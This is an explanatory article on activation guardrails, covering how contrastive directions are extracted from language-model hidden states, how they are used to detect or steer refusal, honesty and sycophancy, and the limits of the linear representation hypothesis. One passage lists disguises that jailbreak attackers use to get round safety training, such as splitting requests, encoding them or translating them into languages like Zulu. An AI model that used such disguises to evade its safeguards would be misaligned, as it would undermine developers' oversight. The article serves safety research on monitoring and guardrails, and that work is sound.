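# Activation guardrails: steering language models with contrastive directions in their hidden states

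## Hidden states, concepts and guardrails

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, that the user never sees. An activation guardrail is a safeguard that checks these numbers for signs of a problem, such as a harmful request, or changes them to alter the model's answer. To build many of these guardrails, developers run the model on pairs of opposite examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, subtract one set of activations from the other, and treat the difference as a direction that tracks honesty. They can then measure how far a new input's activations lie along that direction, or push them further along it. The method is appealing because it requires no retraining and little extra computation. It is harder to establish whether the direction really represents honesty and whether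 the push changes only what the developers meant to change.

### From a prompt to a hidden state

Llama 3.1 8B is a model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. When it is given the prompt "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on this family of models, the vocabulary holds 128,000 tokens and an English token averages 3.94 characters, so the prompt comes to about eight tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, in this case 4,096 of them.

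These vectors then pass through 32 layers. Llama is a transformer, the standard network design for language models, and each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "knife" can come to carry something about "sharpen". A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes a contribution of the same size, 4,096 numbers, and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After layer $l$ the vector for a token is

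$$h_l = e + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_l$$

where $e$ is the starting vector and $c_k$ is whatever layer $k$ added. The vector $h_l$ is the token's hidden state at layer $l$. Counting the starting vector there are 33 of them per token, which is presumably why *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024), a comparison of 104 models, lists Llama 3.1 8B with 33 layers. For the knife prompt that makes 264 vectors, or slightly more than a million numbers.

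After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the computation, so a program with access to the hidden states can intervene during the prompt and at every token of the answer.

Elhage and colleagues describe two consequences of the additive design. First, information that a layer adds persists unless a later layer removes it, so a vector that an engineer adds at layer 13 is still available at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. Second, one could rotate the whole 4,096-dimensional space, adjust the model's weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. The design of the residual stream therefore gives no reason to treat an individual coordinate, such as coordinate 17, as a natural unit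 of meaning, and researchers instead look for concepts along directions that may involve all 4,096 coordinates.

### Length, dot product and projection

Vectors with 4,096 entries follow the same geometry as vectors with two. Let a hidden state be $h = (2, 1)$ and a direction be $d = (3, 4)$. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so $d$ has length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. Dividing $d$ by 5 gives $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which points the same way and has length 1.

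The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so $h \cdot u = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$. Because $u$ has length 1, this number measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of $u$, and a negative value would mean that $h$ extends in the opposite direction. Even a long vector can have a dot product of zero with $u$. The state $(4, -3)$ has length 5, more than twice the length of $h$, but its dot product with $u$ is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$.

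The projection of $h$ onto $u$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $u$. It equals the score times the direction, or $2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting it from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a dot product of zero with $u$. If $u$ tracked a concept, this remainder would be the hidden state with that concept removed and everything else left in place. To compare the orientation of two vectors regardless of length, researchers divide the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. This gives the cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, which is about 0.89 for $h$ and $u$.

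### Where a guardrail can act

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) surveyed guardrails against jailbreaks in *SoK*. Jailbreaks are prompts that attackers write to get round a model's safety training. The survey defines a guardrail as a check that takes some content (the prompt, the response, or the model's internal features) and returns either *allow* or *block*. If the result is *block*, the system replaces the response with a stock refusal. The survey groups guardrails by whether they act before the model runs, while it runs, or on the finished answer.

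The familiar kind of guardrail works on text. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, gives the example of NeMo Guardrails, an open-source package that keeps a chatbot off unwanted topics using dialogue rules that developers write in a small language called Colang. Such filters do not need access to the model's internals, but the wording of a request may not reveal its intent. *GAVEL* (2026), which presents a guardrail built on hidden states, cites this as a reason to look beyond the text. Wang and colleagues list some of the disguises that attackers use: substituting words, splitting requests into innocuous-looking parts, encoding them, and translating them into languages in which safety training tends to be weaker, such as Zulu. Hidden states may not reveal the disguised intent either, so researchers have to test this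 for each attack.

Activation guardrails also require access to the model's hidden states. A company that runs its own model has this access, and so does anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. A customer who uses a closed model through an API sees only text, so only the provider can install an activation guardrail, and it may not have done so.

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that stay constant while the model runs. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the weights for every later prompt. Wang and colleagues don't count fine-tuning as a guardrail because, by their definition, a guardrail leaves the weights unchanged. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives a wider list of places to intervene: the weights, the prompt, the tokens' starting vectors, the activations, and the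 decoding step, where the model picks its next token.

Some edits to activations can be made in the weights instead. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, that adding a fixed vector to the activations in a feed-forward layer is equivalent to changing that layer's bias, a constant that belongs to the weights. So a developer who wants the same edit on every token could build it into the model once. An edit that should happen on only some inputs can't be replaced by a constant in this way and needs a rule that runs alongside the model.

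### Reading a hidden state and editing it

A program can read a hidden state without changing it. In the example above, it would compute the score 2.0, compare it with a threshold, and perhaps raise an alarm. *GAVEL* is a guardrail of this sort. A program can also edit a hidden state by replacing it with a different vector, and every later layer then computes from the replacement. Researchers call a direction used for editing a steering vector. The steering coefficient is the number that scales this vector and sets the strength of the edit.

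In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) organised their field around this division, calling the two parts representation reading and representation control. They also warned that what works for reading may fail for control. For example, if the harmful prompts in a sample happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a direction that tracks length will sort the sample very well, but pushing hidden states along it will do nothing about harm. Reading alone establishes only a correlation. To support a causal claim, Zou and colleagues ask researchers to strengthen or suppress the activity and observe whether behaviour changes. They also describe removing the activity to test whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after removal to test whether it is sufficient. Their own experiments mostly test for correlation or strengthen and suppress the activity, and they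 treat successful control as a reason to trust a reading method more.

Researchers usually read hidden states with a probe, a small classifier, most often linear, trained on labelled states to predict some property of the input. *UniSteer* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal, sentiment, style and task complexity among the properties that probes and related unsupervised methods have detected. A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold, so its output is again a dot product.

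A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without choosing a concept in advance, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They then look for features that match something a person can name. Wehner and colleagues note that this takes far more data than looking for one concept, partly because it yields so many concepts.

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe what a hidden state contains. A circuit is a set of causally connected parts of the model that together compute a given behaviour. Finding one means explaining how the contents of the hidden state got there and what the model does with them. Zou and colleagues deliberately contrasted their approach with circuit research, studying whole patterns of activity instead of the connections between parts.

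### How contrastive steering developed

The underlying arithmetic is older than today's language models. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) traces it to word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector near "queen". By 2022 researchers could steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, but they had to run a separate optimisation to find each vector.

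Turner and colleagues removed the optimisation step in a paper first released in August 2023 as *Activation addition: Steering language models without optimization*. They ran a model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first, and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it processed a different prompt. With the "Love" vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from roughly 2% to more than 90%. This demonstrated the mechanism but was hardly yet a safeguard, because a change of topic is easy to produce and count, and GPT-2-XL was a small model even then.

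In October 2023, Zou and colleagues followed with a much wider range of targets, including honesty, power-seeking, emotion and fairness. In December 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question with two opposite answers. They averaged the differences, expecting this to cancel out the quirks of any one pair. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on chat models that Meta had already trained for safety. This applied the technique to the behaviours and the kind of model that guardrails are for. *REVEAL* (October 2026) still introduces the field through these three works, among others, and still divides it into reading and control.

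Wehner and colleagues give the most useful general scheme. They describe a pipeline that identifies, operationalises and controls a representation.

- Identification takes a model and a set of texts and returns what they call a concept operator, an object meant to capture how the model represents the concept. Contrasting examples are one route to it. Others optimise the operator for the outputs it produces, or pick it from features that a sparse autoencoder has learned.
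- Operationalisation settles what kind of object the operator is. Choosing a vector presupposes that the concept corresponds to a straight direction. The true shape might be curved, and then a vector is at best an approximation.
- Control applies a steering function, which combines the operator with the activations or weights of the model as it processes new text.

The scheme is useful when steering fails, because any of the stages can be at fault. The example texts may not have brought out the concept, the model may not represent the concept as a direction in its hidden states, or the edit may have been made at the wrong layer or strength. A disappointing result alone is not enough to identify which of these happened.

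The terms activation steering, activation engineering and representation engineering overlap heavily. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) use "contrastive activation engineering" for methods that start from contrasting examples. The established name for making an edit only under some condition is conditional activation steering, as in the title of *GAPS* (2026). Here, "contrastive activation filter", which is not an established term, means a contrastive direction together with an edit and a gate. The gate is the rule that turns the edit on or off, or sets its strength, for a given hidden state.

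Suppose a developer has a direction on which harmful requests score high, and sets the threshold at 1.5. The knife question scores 0.2, so its hidden states go on to the next layer unchanged. A request for bomb-making instructions scores 2.0, so the filter adds a steering vector that makes a refusal more likely. The test and the edit can use the same direction or different ones. A direction used only for the test is called a condition vector. In Wehner and colleagues' pipeline, the gate belongs to the control stage, which covers where, when and how an edit takes place.

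## Finding a direction from contrasting examples

The filter in the knife example started from a direction on which harmful requests score high. Extracting such a direction from contrasting examples involves choices that are easy to treat as routine. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 settings that someone has to fix between building the example pairs and applying the edit. The settings that shape the direction are the texts, the token and layer where the hidden states are read, and the formula that turns the recorded numbers into one vector.

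### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

As a simplification, write the two hidden states of a contrast pair as sums:

$$h^+ = s + c^+ + q^+, \qquad h^- = s + c^- + q^-$$

Here $s$ stands for what the two texts share, such as topic, language and chat format. The term $c$ is the contribution of the concept, and $q$ covers whatever else differs between the texts. Subtracting gives

$$h^+ - h^- = (c^+ - c^-) + (q^+ - q^-)$$

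Subtraction cancels what the hidden states share, so the developer doesn't need to identify it. This shared part can be most of the vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of prompts that called for a particular behaviour with those of the same prompts without the instruction and examples. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.77 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the first two models especially, a single unsubtracted hidden state would be a poor direction because much of it would reflect the question and the format. The cancellation is only approximate. A transformer's layers are non-linear, so the effect of a concept can depend on the topic, and some shared content may remain after subtraction.

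The term $q^+ - q^-$ is the confound. Averaging over many pairs shrinks it if it varies at random from pair to pair, but if it points the same way every time, adding more pairs only estimates it more precisely. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state tracks honesty and the second tracks length, and an honest and a dishonest answer of equal length differ by (2, 0). Suppose also that every honest example is longer than its dishonest counterpart, so that the difference becomes (2, 2). A short honest answer at (1, −1) and a long dishonest one at (−1, 1) both score zero on this direction, so it doesn't separate them. Adding it to a hidden state would push towards longer answers as much as towards honest ones.

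### One question, two answer letters

The contrastive activation addition of Panickssery and colleagues keeps the confound small by making the two texts of a pair almost identical. One of their questions asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A is consent and option B is refusal. The positive text is the question and its options followed by "(A)", and the negative text is the same question followed by "(B)". The target behaviour here is corrigibility, meaning that the model accepts correction by its developers. The model generates nothing at this stage. The developer feeds in both texts, reads the hidden state at the answer letter, and averages the differences over $N$ pairs:

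$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_l(x_i^+) - h_l(x_i^-)\right)$$

This is the mean difference at layer $l$.

The answer letter is still a confound. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the hidden states and found that they always separate by letter, whether or not they also separate by behaviour. If the positive answer is A in a fraction $p$ of the pairs, and $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of the two letters, the average contains the leftover term $(2p-1)(a-b)$. This term is zero when A is the positive answer in half the pairs. When A is the positive answer in 60% of pairs, a fifth of the full letter difference stays in the direction.

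The average of the differences equals the difference of the two group averages, so this estimator gives the same result however the developer matches positive texts with negative ones. Careful pairing helps because it puts the same questions in both groups. Deshpande and colleagues used some of the same data on sycophancy and hallucination, but they split the pairs into two pools and drew 128 random matches, so topics cancel only on average in their vectors. They also surveyed earlier practice and found no agreement on how many pairs are enough, with many studies arguing for a handful and others using thousands.

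### An example with six hidden states

If three positive hidden states are (4, 3), (5, 1) and (3, 2), and three negative ones are (1, −1), (0, −2) and (2, −3), the positives average (4, 2) and the negatives average (1, −2). The mean difference is therefore (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8).

Adding the undivided vector, (3, 4), to the average negative state moves it onto the average positive state. Dividing the vector by its length discards the distance between the two averages, so the steering coefficient alone sets the strength of the shift. Deshpande and colleagues treat the two versions as separate methods. In the example, a coefficient of 1 shifts the state by 5 with the undivided vector and by 1 with the divided one, so published coefficients are hard to compare without knowing which version the researchers used.

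### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou and colleagues wanted a procedure that needed almost no labels. Their method, which they named Linear Artificial Tomography after brain scanning, has three steps.

In the first, the researcher designs a template that elicits the concept. For a concept such as truthfulness, the template presents a statement, asks the model to consider how truthful the statement is, and ends just before the model would give its answer. Zou and colleagues report that vivid examples alone do not reliably produce a usable signal, whereas unlabelled statements inside such a template can. For what they call functions, such as lying, they write one prompt that requires the function and one that does not, and combine each with the same instruction and response.

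The second step is to choose which token to read. By default they read the last token of the template, immediately before the model would answer, but reading the word that names the concept can also work. In a test of which of two situations is more pleasant, reading the token "happiness" gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and reading the last token did so in the middle and later layers. For functions, they read every token of the response because they reason that the model has to engage the function whenever it produces a token.

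In the third step they fit a linear model, usually principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They apply it to the differences between hidden states and call the first component the reading vector. They typically use only 5 to 128 examples.

Standard principal component analysis first centres the data by subtracting their average, which here removes the direction the developer is looking for. In the example, the pair differences are (3, 4), (5, 3) and (1, 5), and their average is (3, 4). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0), (2, −1) and (−2, 1), which vary only along (2, −1). The procedure therefore finds this direction, which shows how the pair differences vary and lies about 80 degrees from their mean.

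Entering each pair in both orders fixes this. The six differences are then ±(3, 4), ±(5, 3) and ±(1, 5), their average is zero, and centring changes nothing. The sum of their outer products is twice the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 35 & 32 \\ 32 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its leading eigenvector is about (0.62, 0.78), within two degrees of the mean difference. Zou and colleagues get nearly the same effect by flipping the sign of every second difference. With many pairs the flipped and unflipped ones roughly cancel in the average. With only the three pairs above the cancellation is rough, and alternating signs gives about (0.69, 0.72). For concepts they can skip the flipping, since they subtract unlabelled examples from each other and the differences already point both ways.

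The drawback is that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the calculation doesn't show whether truthfulness increases along the vector or against it. Zou and colleagues use a few labelled examples to determine this and to pick the layer. To test how little data the method needs, they found directions from three small sets of examples and used each direction to score the answer options in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The sets were 50 school science questions, five examples written by a model, and six sample questions. Averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, accuracy was 57%, 61% and 61% respectively. Picking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability gave 32%.

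Small samples are risky because, with far fewer examples than coordinates, the texts may happen to share some superficial feature, which the first component then tracks. Zou and colleagues give this as the reason a small fraction of their runs scored well below the average.

Principal component analysis on centred differences fails in the example, but it was the strongest of Ye and colleagues' estimators. This may be because their pairs differ mainly in how strongly they express the target. Differences of (1.5, 2), (3, 4) and (6, 8), for instance, would still vary along (3, 4) after centring. A developer can check whether a given set of pairs behaves like this by comparing the component with the mean difference.

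### Probe weights and the Recursive Feature Machine

The other two estimators learn to predict a label. For a linear probe, the direction is the vector of learned weights, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes.

A probe fitted by least squares to the six states gives about (0.67, 0.74), five degrees away from the mean difference. It tilts because, within each group, states with a larger first coordinate tend to have a smaller second one. Weighting the two coordinates more evenly lets these fluctuations cancel, which makes the groups easier to separate. The mean difference ignores such correlations and describes how far apart the groups lie. The direction that best separates the examples may therefore differ from the displacement that turns one kind into the other. A further problem in 4,096 dimensions is that many directions perfectly separate a few hundred training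 examples. Deshpande and colleagues select one by using a penalty that favours small weights.

| Estimator | Direction in the example | Angle from the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (0.60, 0.80) | 0° |
| Principal component, centred differences | (0.89, −0.45) | 80° |
| Principal component, both orders | (0.62, 0.78) | 2° |
| Linear probe, least squares | (0.67, 0.74) | 5° |

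The Recursive Feature Machine drops the assumption that the predictor is linear. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, applied it to language models, and *Science* published the work in February 2026. The procedure starts with kernel ridge regression, which predicts the label of a hidden state from the labels of the training states, giving more weight to those nearby. The result is a smooth function $f$. At each training state $h_i$ the gradient $\nabla f(h_i)$ points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The algorithm averages the outer products of these gradients:

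$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

It then uses $M$ to change how it measures distance, giving more weight to differences along directions that matter for the label. It refits $f$ and repeats the process. The final direction is the leading eigenvector of $M$ from the round with the best predictor. The gradients are largest on average along this direction.

If $f$ were linear, its gradient would be the same weight vector $w$ everywhere, $M$ would be $ww^{\top}$, and the method would return the probe's direction. The two directions differ when the label depends nonlinearly on the hidden state. Suppose the negatives lie in the middle of a line and the positives at both ends. The mean difference is then close to zero, but the gradients are large along the line, so the Recursive Feature Machine finds it. A developer could use this line for detection, with a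 threshold on each side of the middle, but it would be a bad steering vector because neither end represents "more" of the concept. Like a principal component, the eigenvector has no inherent sign. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets the sign of every direction it extracts so that scores along it correlate positively with the labels.

Beaglehole and colleagues looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and attachments to places. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of a direction for "conspiracy theorist", which is found using 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that are not. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took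 under a minute on a single A100 graphics processor and fewer than 500 examples. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one processor to compute a mean difference, so speed is hardly a reason to choose between the two methods.

Not all of the directions found for the 512 concepts work. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, ran the same benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B with the original choice of token, and steering succeeded for 49.3% of the concepts. Radhakrishnan co-wrote both papers, so this isn't a hostile replication. Most of the failures had little to do with the estimator.

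### Choosing the layer

A concept may be easy to read at one layer and absent a few layers earlier, and researchers usually compute a separate direction for each layer. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues found that positive and negative examples of refusal form separate clusters at layer 10 but not at layer 9. Such clusters appear about a third of the way through the model for the behaviours they studied.

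To choose where to steer, they added and subtracted each layer's vector in turn and measured the effect on 50 questions not used to extract the vectors. The effects were largest around layer 13 in the 7B model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model, slightly after the layers where the clusters appear. A direction at an even later layer may still separate the examples well, but an edit there leaves the model fewer layers to act on it.

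Zou and colleagues read from the layer with the highest accuracy on a few validation examples. This method can pick a poor layer when there are very few examples. When the same six TruthfulQA sample questions were used to find the direction and choose the layer, the 13B model reached 54.2%, although its best layer would have given 64.2%. The gap was about one percentage point for the 70B model. The best-layer figures need caution because identifying that layer requires the test answers.

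Some researchers avoid the search by steering at all layers, as Deshpande and colleagues do in their main experiments. Davarmanesh and colleagues use a statistical test, described below, to check whether each layer carries the concept, and steer only at the layers that pass.

### Choosing the token

In the 512-concept benchmark, each positive prompt consists of an instruction (for example, to personify someone who is afraid of marriage), then a general statement (for example, that life is what you make of it), and then a request for the model's thoughts. The negative prompts omit the instruction. Every prompt ends with the same four chat-formatting tokens: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. All four come after the instruction, so attention can carry information about it to any of them.

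Davarmanesh and colleagues kept the prompts and the Recursive Feature Machine fixed and changed only which of the four tokens they read. Steering succeeded for 74.5% of the fears with the opening marker, but for 10.3% with the closing marker, which the original work had used. For moods, the opening marker gave 72.5% and the closing marker 99.0%. Averaged over the five classes, the success rates for the four tokens were 61.3%, 26.6%, 49.3% and 39.9%. The other estimators, including the mean difference, showed a similar pattern. A developer who tried only the closing marker would have wrongly concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears.

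Four tokens at 32 layers allow $4^{32}$ combinations, which is too many to try. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead pick the token at each layer that attends most strongly to the opening instruction. This raised the average to 78.2%. Picking the token whose hidden states differ most between positive and negative prompts helped less. They suggest this is due to a confound of the kind described above. The extra instruction changes the position of every later token in the prompt, and that alone can make hidden states differ.

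They made two more changes. They replaced the labels 1 and 0 with the chosen token's attention to the instruction, because an instruction may bring out the concept strongly with one statement and hardly at all with another. They also steered only the layers where this attention was significantly higher than chance. With all three changes, about 95% of the concepts became steerable on Llama 3.1 8B. The attention rule depends on positive examples that contain an explicit instruction, which pairs that differ only in an answer letter lack.

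### Before the answer or after it

In July 2026, Ye and colleagues tested the common intuition that a direction for cheerful answers should come from cheerful text. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of target: mentioning a given thing such as coffee, adopting a style or persona, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. They kept the estimators and the form of the edit constant, and varied which text the model read and whether they took the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. An output counted as a success if a judge model rated it as both showing the target and readable.

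| Text that the model read | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

These success rates are averaged over the models. Text that openly displays the behaviour does worst when used alone, and the best source contains no answer. The ranking varies between models. In Qwen2.5 7B, averaging over instruction, question and answer did slightly better, at 0.527 against 0.506.

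Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by what the model is computing at each point. Just before an answer begins, the hidden state has to prepare the behaviour, and they call this an execution-boundary state. After the behaviour appears in the text, a hidden state may only record it. This idea is hard to test with style, because halfway through a cheerful answer the model is both recording cheerfulness and preparing more of it. They therefore used 16 tasks with one-word answers, such as giving the opposite of "big", where the model has nothing left to prepare after the word "small". In all three models, directions from before the answer steered far better than directions from text that included it.

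They also tested whether the answer-based directions succeed because of the same preparation. They computed a direction from execution-boundary states and removed its projection from the answer-based directions. For the average over instruction, question and answer, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. These drops support the explanation, although success remained well above zero.

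The finding gives a reason for Linear Artificial Tomography's default of reading concepts at the last token, just before the model would respond. Its implications for contrastive activation addition are less clear. Ye and colleagues group that method with the sources that include an answer, but a bare letter selects an option without spelling it out, so the hidden state at the letter may still encode behaviour to come. They did not test the letter format separately.

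Their last experiment again concerns the quality of the contrast. They wrote prompts with an instruction, three worked examples and a final question whose answer breaks off just before the target word, for instance at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", where the target is "dog". The hidden state at that point contains the preparation for "dog" and everything contributed by the question and the half-finished sentence. They subtracted the hidden state for the same question and half-finished sentence without the instruction and examples from this state. They call this tail subtraction. In the notation used earlier, it makes $s$ as large as possible and keeps $q$ small.

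With the mean difference as the estimator, tail subtraction led to higher success than an ordinary contrast with negative examples. Success rose from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen. Under the ordinary contrast, principal component analysis beat the mean difference in every model, by 17 percentage points in Gemma. With tail subtraction, the two estimators were level in Gemma and less than five points apart in Llama and Qwen. These results suggest that a developer with well-matched pairs can use the mean difference, the simplest estimator, with little loss of success.

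The absolute rates are probably higher than a developer would get in practice, because Ye and colleagues report the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, while a developer has to commit to one setting in advance. When they chose the settings on separate validation questions, reading the last token before the answer still beat averaging over the answer alone. They also mention an earlier study of a few persona traits that reached a different conclusion about source texts. They tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

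## What a direction in activation space stands for

A developer might extract a vector from honest and dishonest examples and find that adding it makes a model's answers more honest. These two results don't establish that the vector is the model's representation of honesty. It might produce honest-sounding text on the test prompts for some other reason, in which case the developer has little basis for expecting it to work on different prompts or at a different strength.

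### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual support for the name is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it by writing a hidden state as the sum of one vector for each concept that the network encodes. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a bulletin from the AI company's interpretability team, quotes a version that also includes intensities:

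$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $x_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. The length of a vector along $w_i$ represents the concept's intensity, and a sum of such vectors represents a combination of concepts.

If this were exactly true, it would explain why contrastive steering works. Two texts that differ only in concept $i$ would have hidden states that differ by $(x_i^+ - x_i^-)\,w_i$, a multiple of the concept's direction. Adding $\alpha w_i$ to any hidden state would raise that concept's intensity by $\alpha$ without changing the intensity of any other concept.

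Even in this ideal case, reading a concept and editing it can require different vectors. Suppose honesty has the direction (1, 0), formality has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a hidden state contains honesty at intensity 2 and formality at intensity 1. The state is then (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the honesty direction is 2.6, which is too high because formality contributes 0.6. The vector (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to formality and gives the correct reading of 2.0. But adding that vector to the state would raise honesty by about 1.56 and lower formality by about 0.94. Changing honesty alone requires the honesty direction itself, which is 37 degrees away from the vector that reads it correctly. Some overlap between concepts is unavoidable when a model has more concepts than coordinates, because a space of 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions.

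Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version that covers only some features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in a counterexample. They counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors. Lee and colleagues propose that every such claim should name a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of inputs, so that an experiment could refute it.

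Their review gives good reasons for being this specific. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Nanda and colleagues found another example in an existing small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones in its hidden states reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%, because the model encoded the pieces linearly relative to the player whose turn it was. A developer looking for a "harmful" direction may have the same problem if the model instead represents a related property, such as "the kind of request I was trained to refuse".

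According to Lee and colleagues, the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, just before the model scores the next token. But experiments find the clearest linear structure, and the most effective steering, in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. These arguments therefore give little support for steering at a middle layer, such as layer 13 of 32.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If a stretched copy of the space counts as the same representation, linear probes can read the same concepts from both, but directions that are perpendicular in one may not be perpendicular in the other. A claim that honesty and refusal are "independent" because their vectors are perpendicular therefore depends on the choice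 of geometry. Perpendicularity is also weak evidence of independence, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

### Days on a circle

The strong version has clear counterexamples. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. They also found that models use these circles for calendar arithmetic in some tasks, such as counting forward from a given day. The abstract reports that moving a hidden state along the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the output as predicted.

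A simplified example with the days of the week on a circle shows how a single steering vector can fail. Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round, so Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78). Subtracting Monday from Tuesday gives (−0.38, 0.78), a vector that moves Monday to Tuesday. Adding the same vector to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest in direction to Thursday rather than Saturday. Moving forward a day is a rotation, and adding a fixed vector cannot do that for all seven days.

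Lee and colleagues list other shapes: spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition, and concentric layers, like an onion's, in which a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) stores token positions.

Olah argues that the original wording of the hypothesis conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. The circle contradicts only the first. Tuesday still has its own direction, and a state can still contain more or less of it, so a probe for Tuesday works. He thinks interpretability research could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but would have to go "back to the drawing board" if features did not add and scale as vectors do.

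Although some concepts are represented as circles, the survey by Lee and colleagues includes evidence of linear representations in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B for four concepts relevant to guardrails: refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and hallucination. These results don't rule out that a concept has a more complex shape and the direction captures only part of it.

### From a working vector to the model's concept

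Researchers often conflate three claims about a direction: that a linear probe can read the concept from hidden states, that adding the vector changes behaviour in the expected way, and that the model itself uses the direction when it processes ordinary text. The third claim is the strongest. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and they stress that probing alone can't establish use.

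The inference that leads from the modest claims to the ambitious one usually goes like this:

1. The vector separates positive examples from negative ones.
2. Adding the vector to hidden states changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept predicts.
3. So the vector is the model's representation of the concept.

Wehner and colleagues make the cautious claim that observing the effect of steering can make researchers more confident that they have found the right representation. This claim about confidence is fair, but concluding that they have found it requires the extra premise that only the model's own representation could pass both tests, which is hard to defend.

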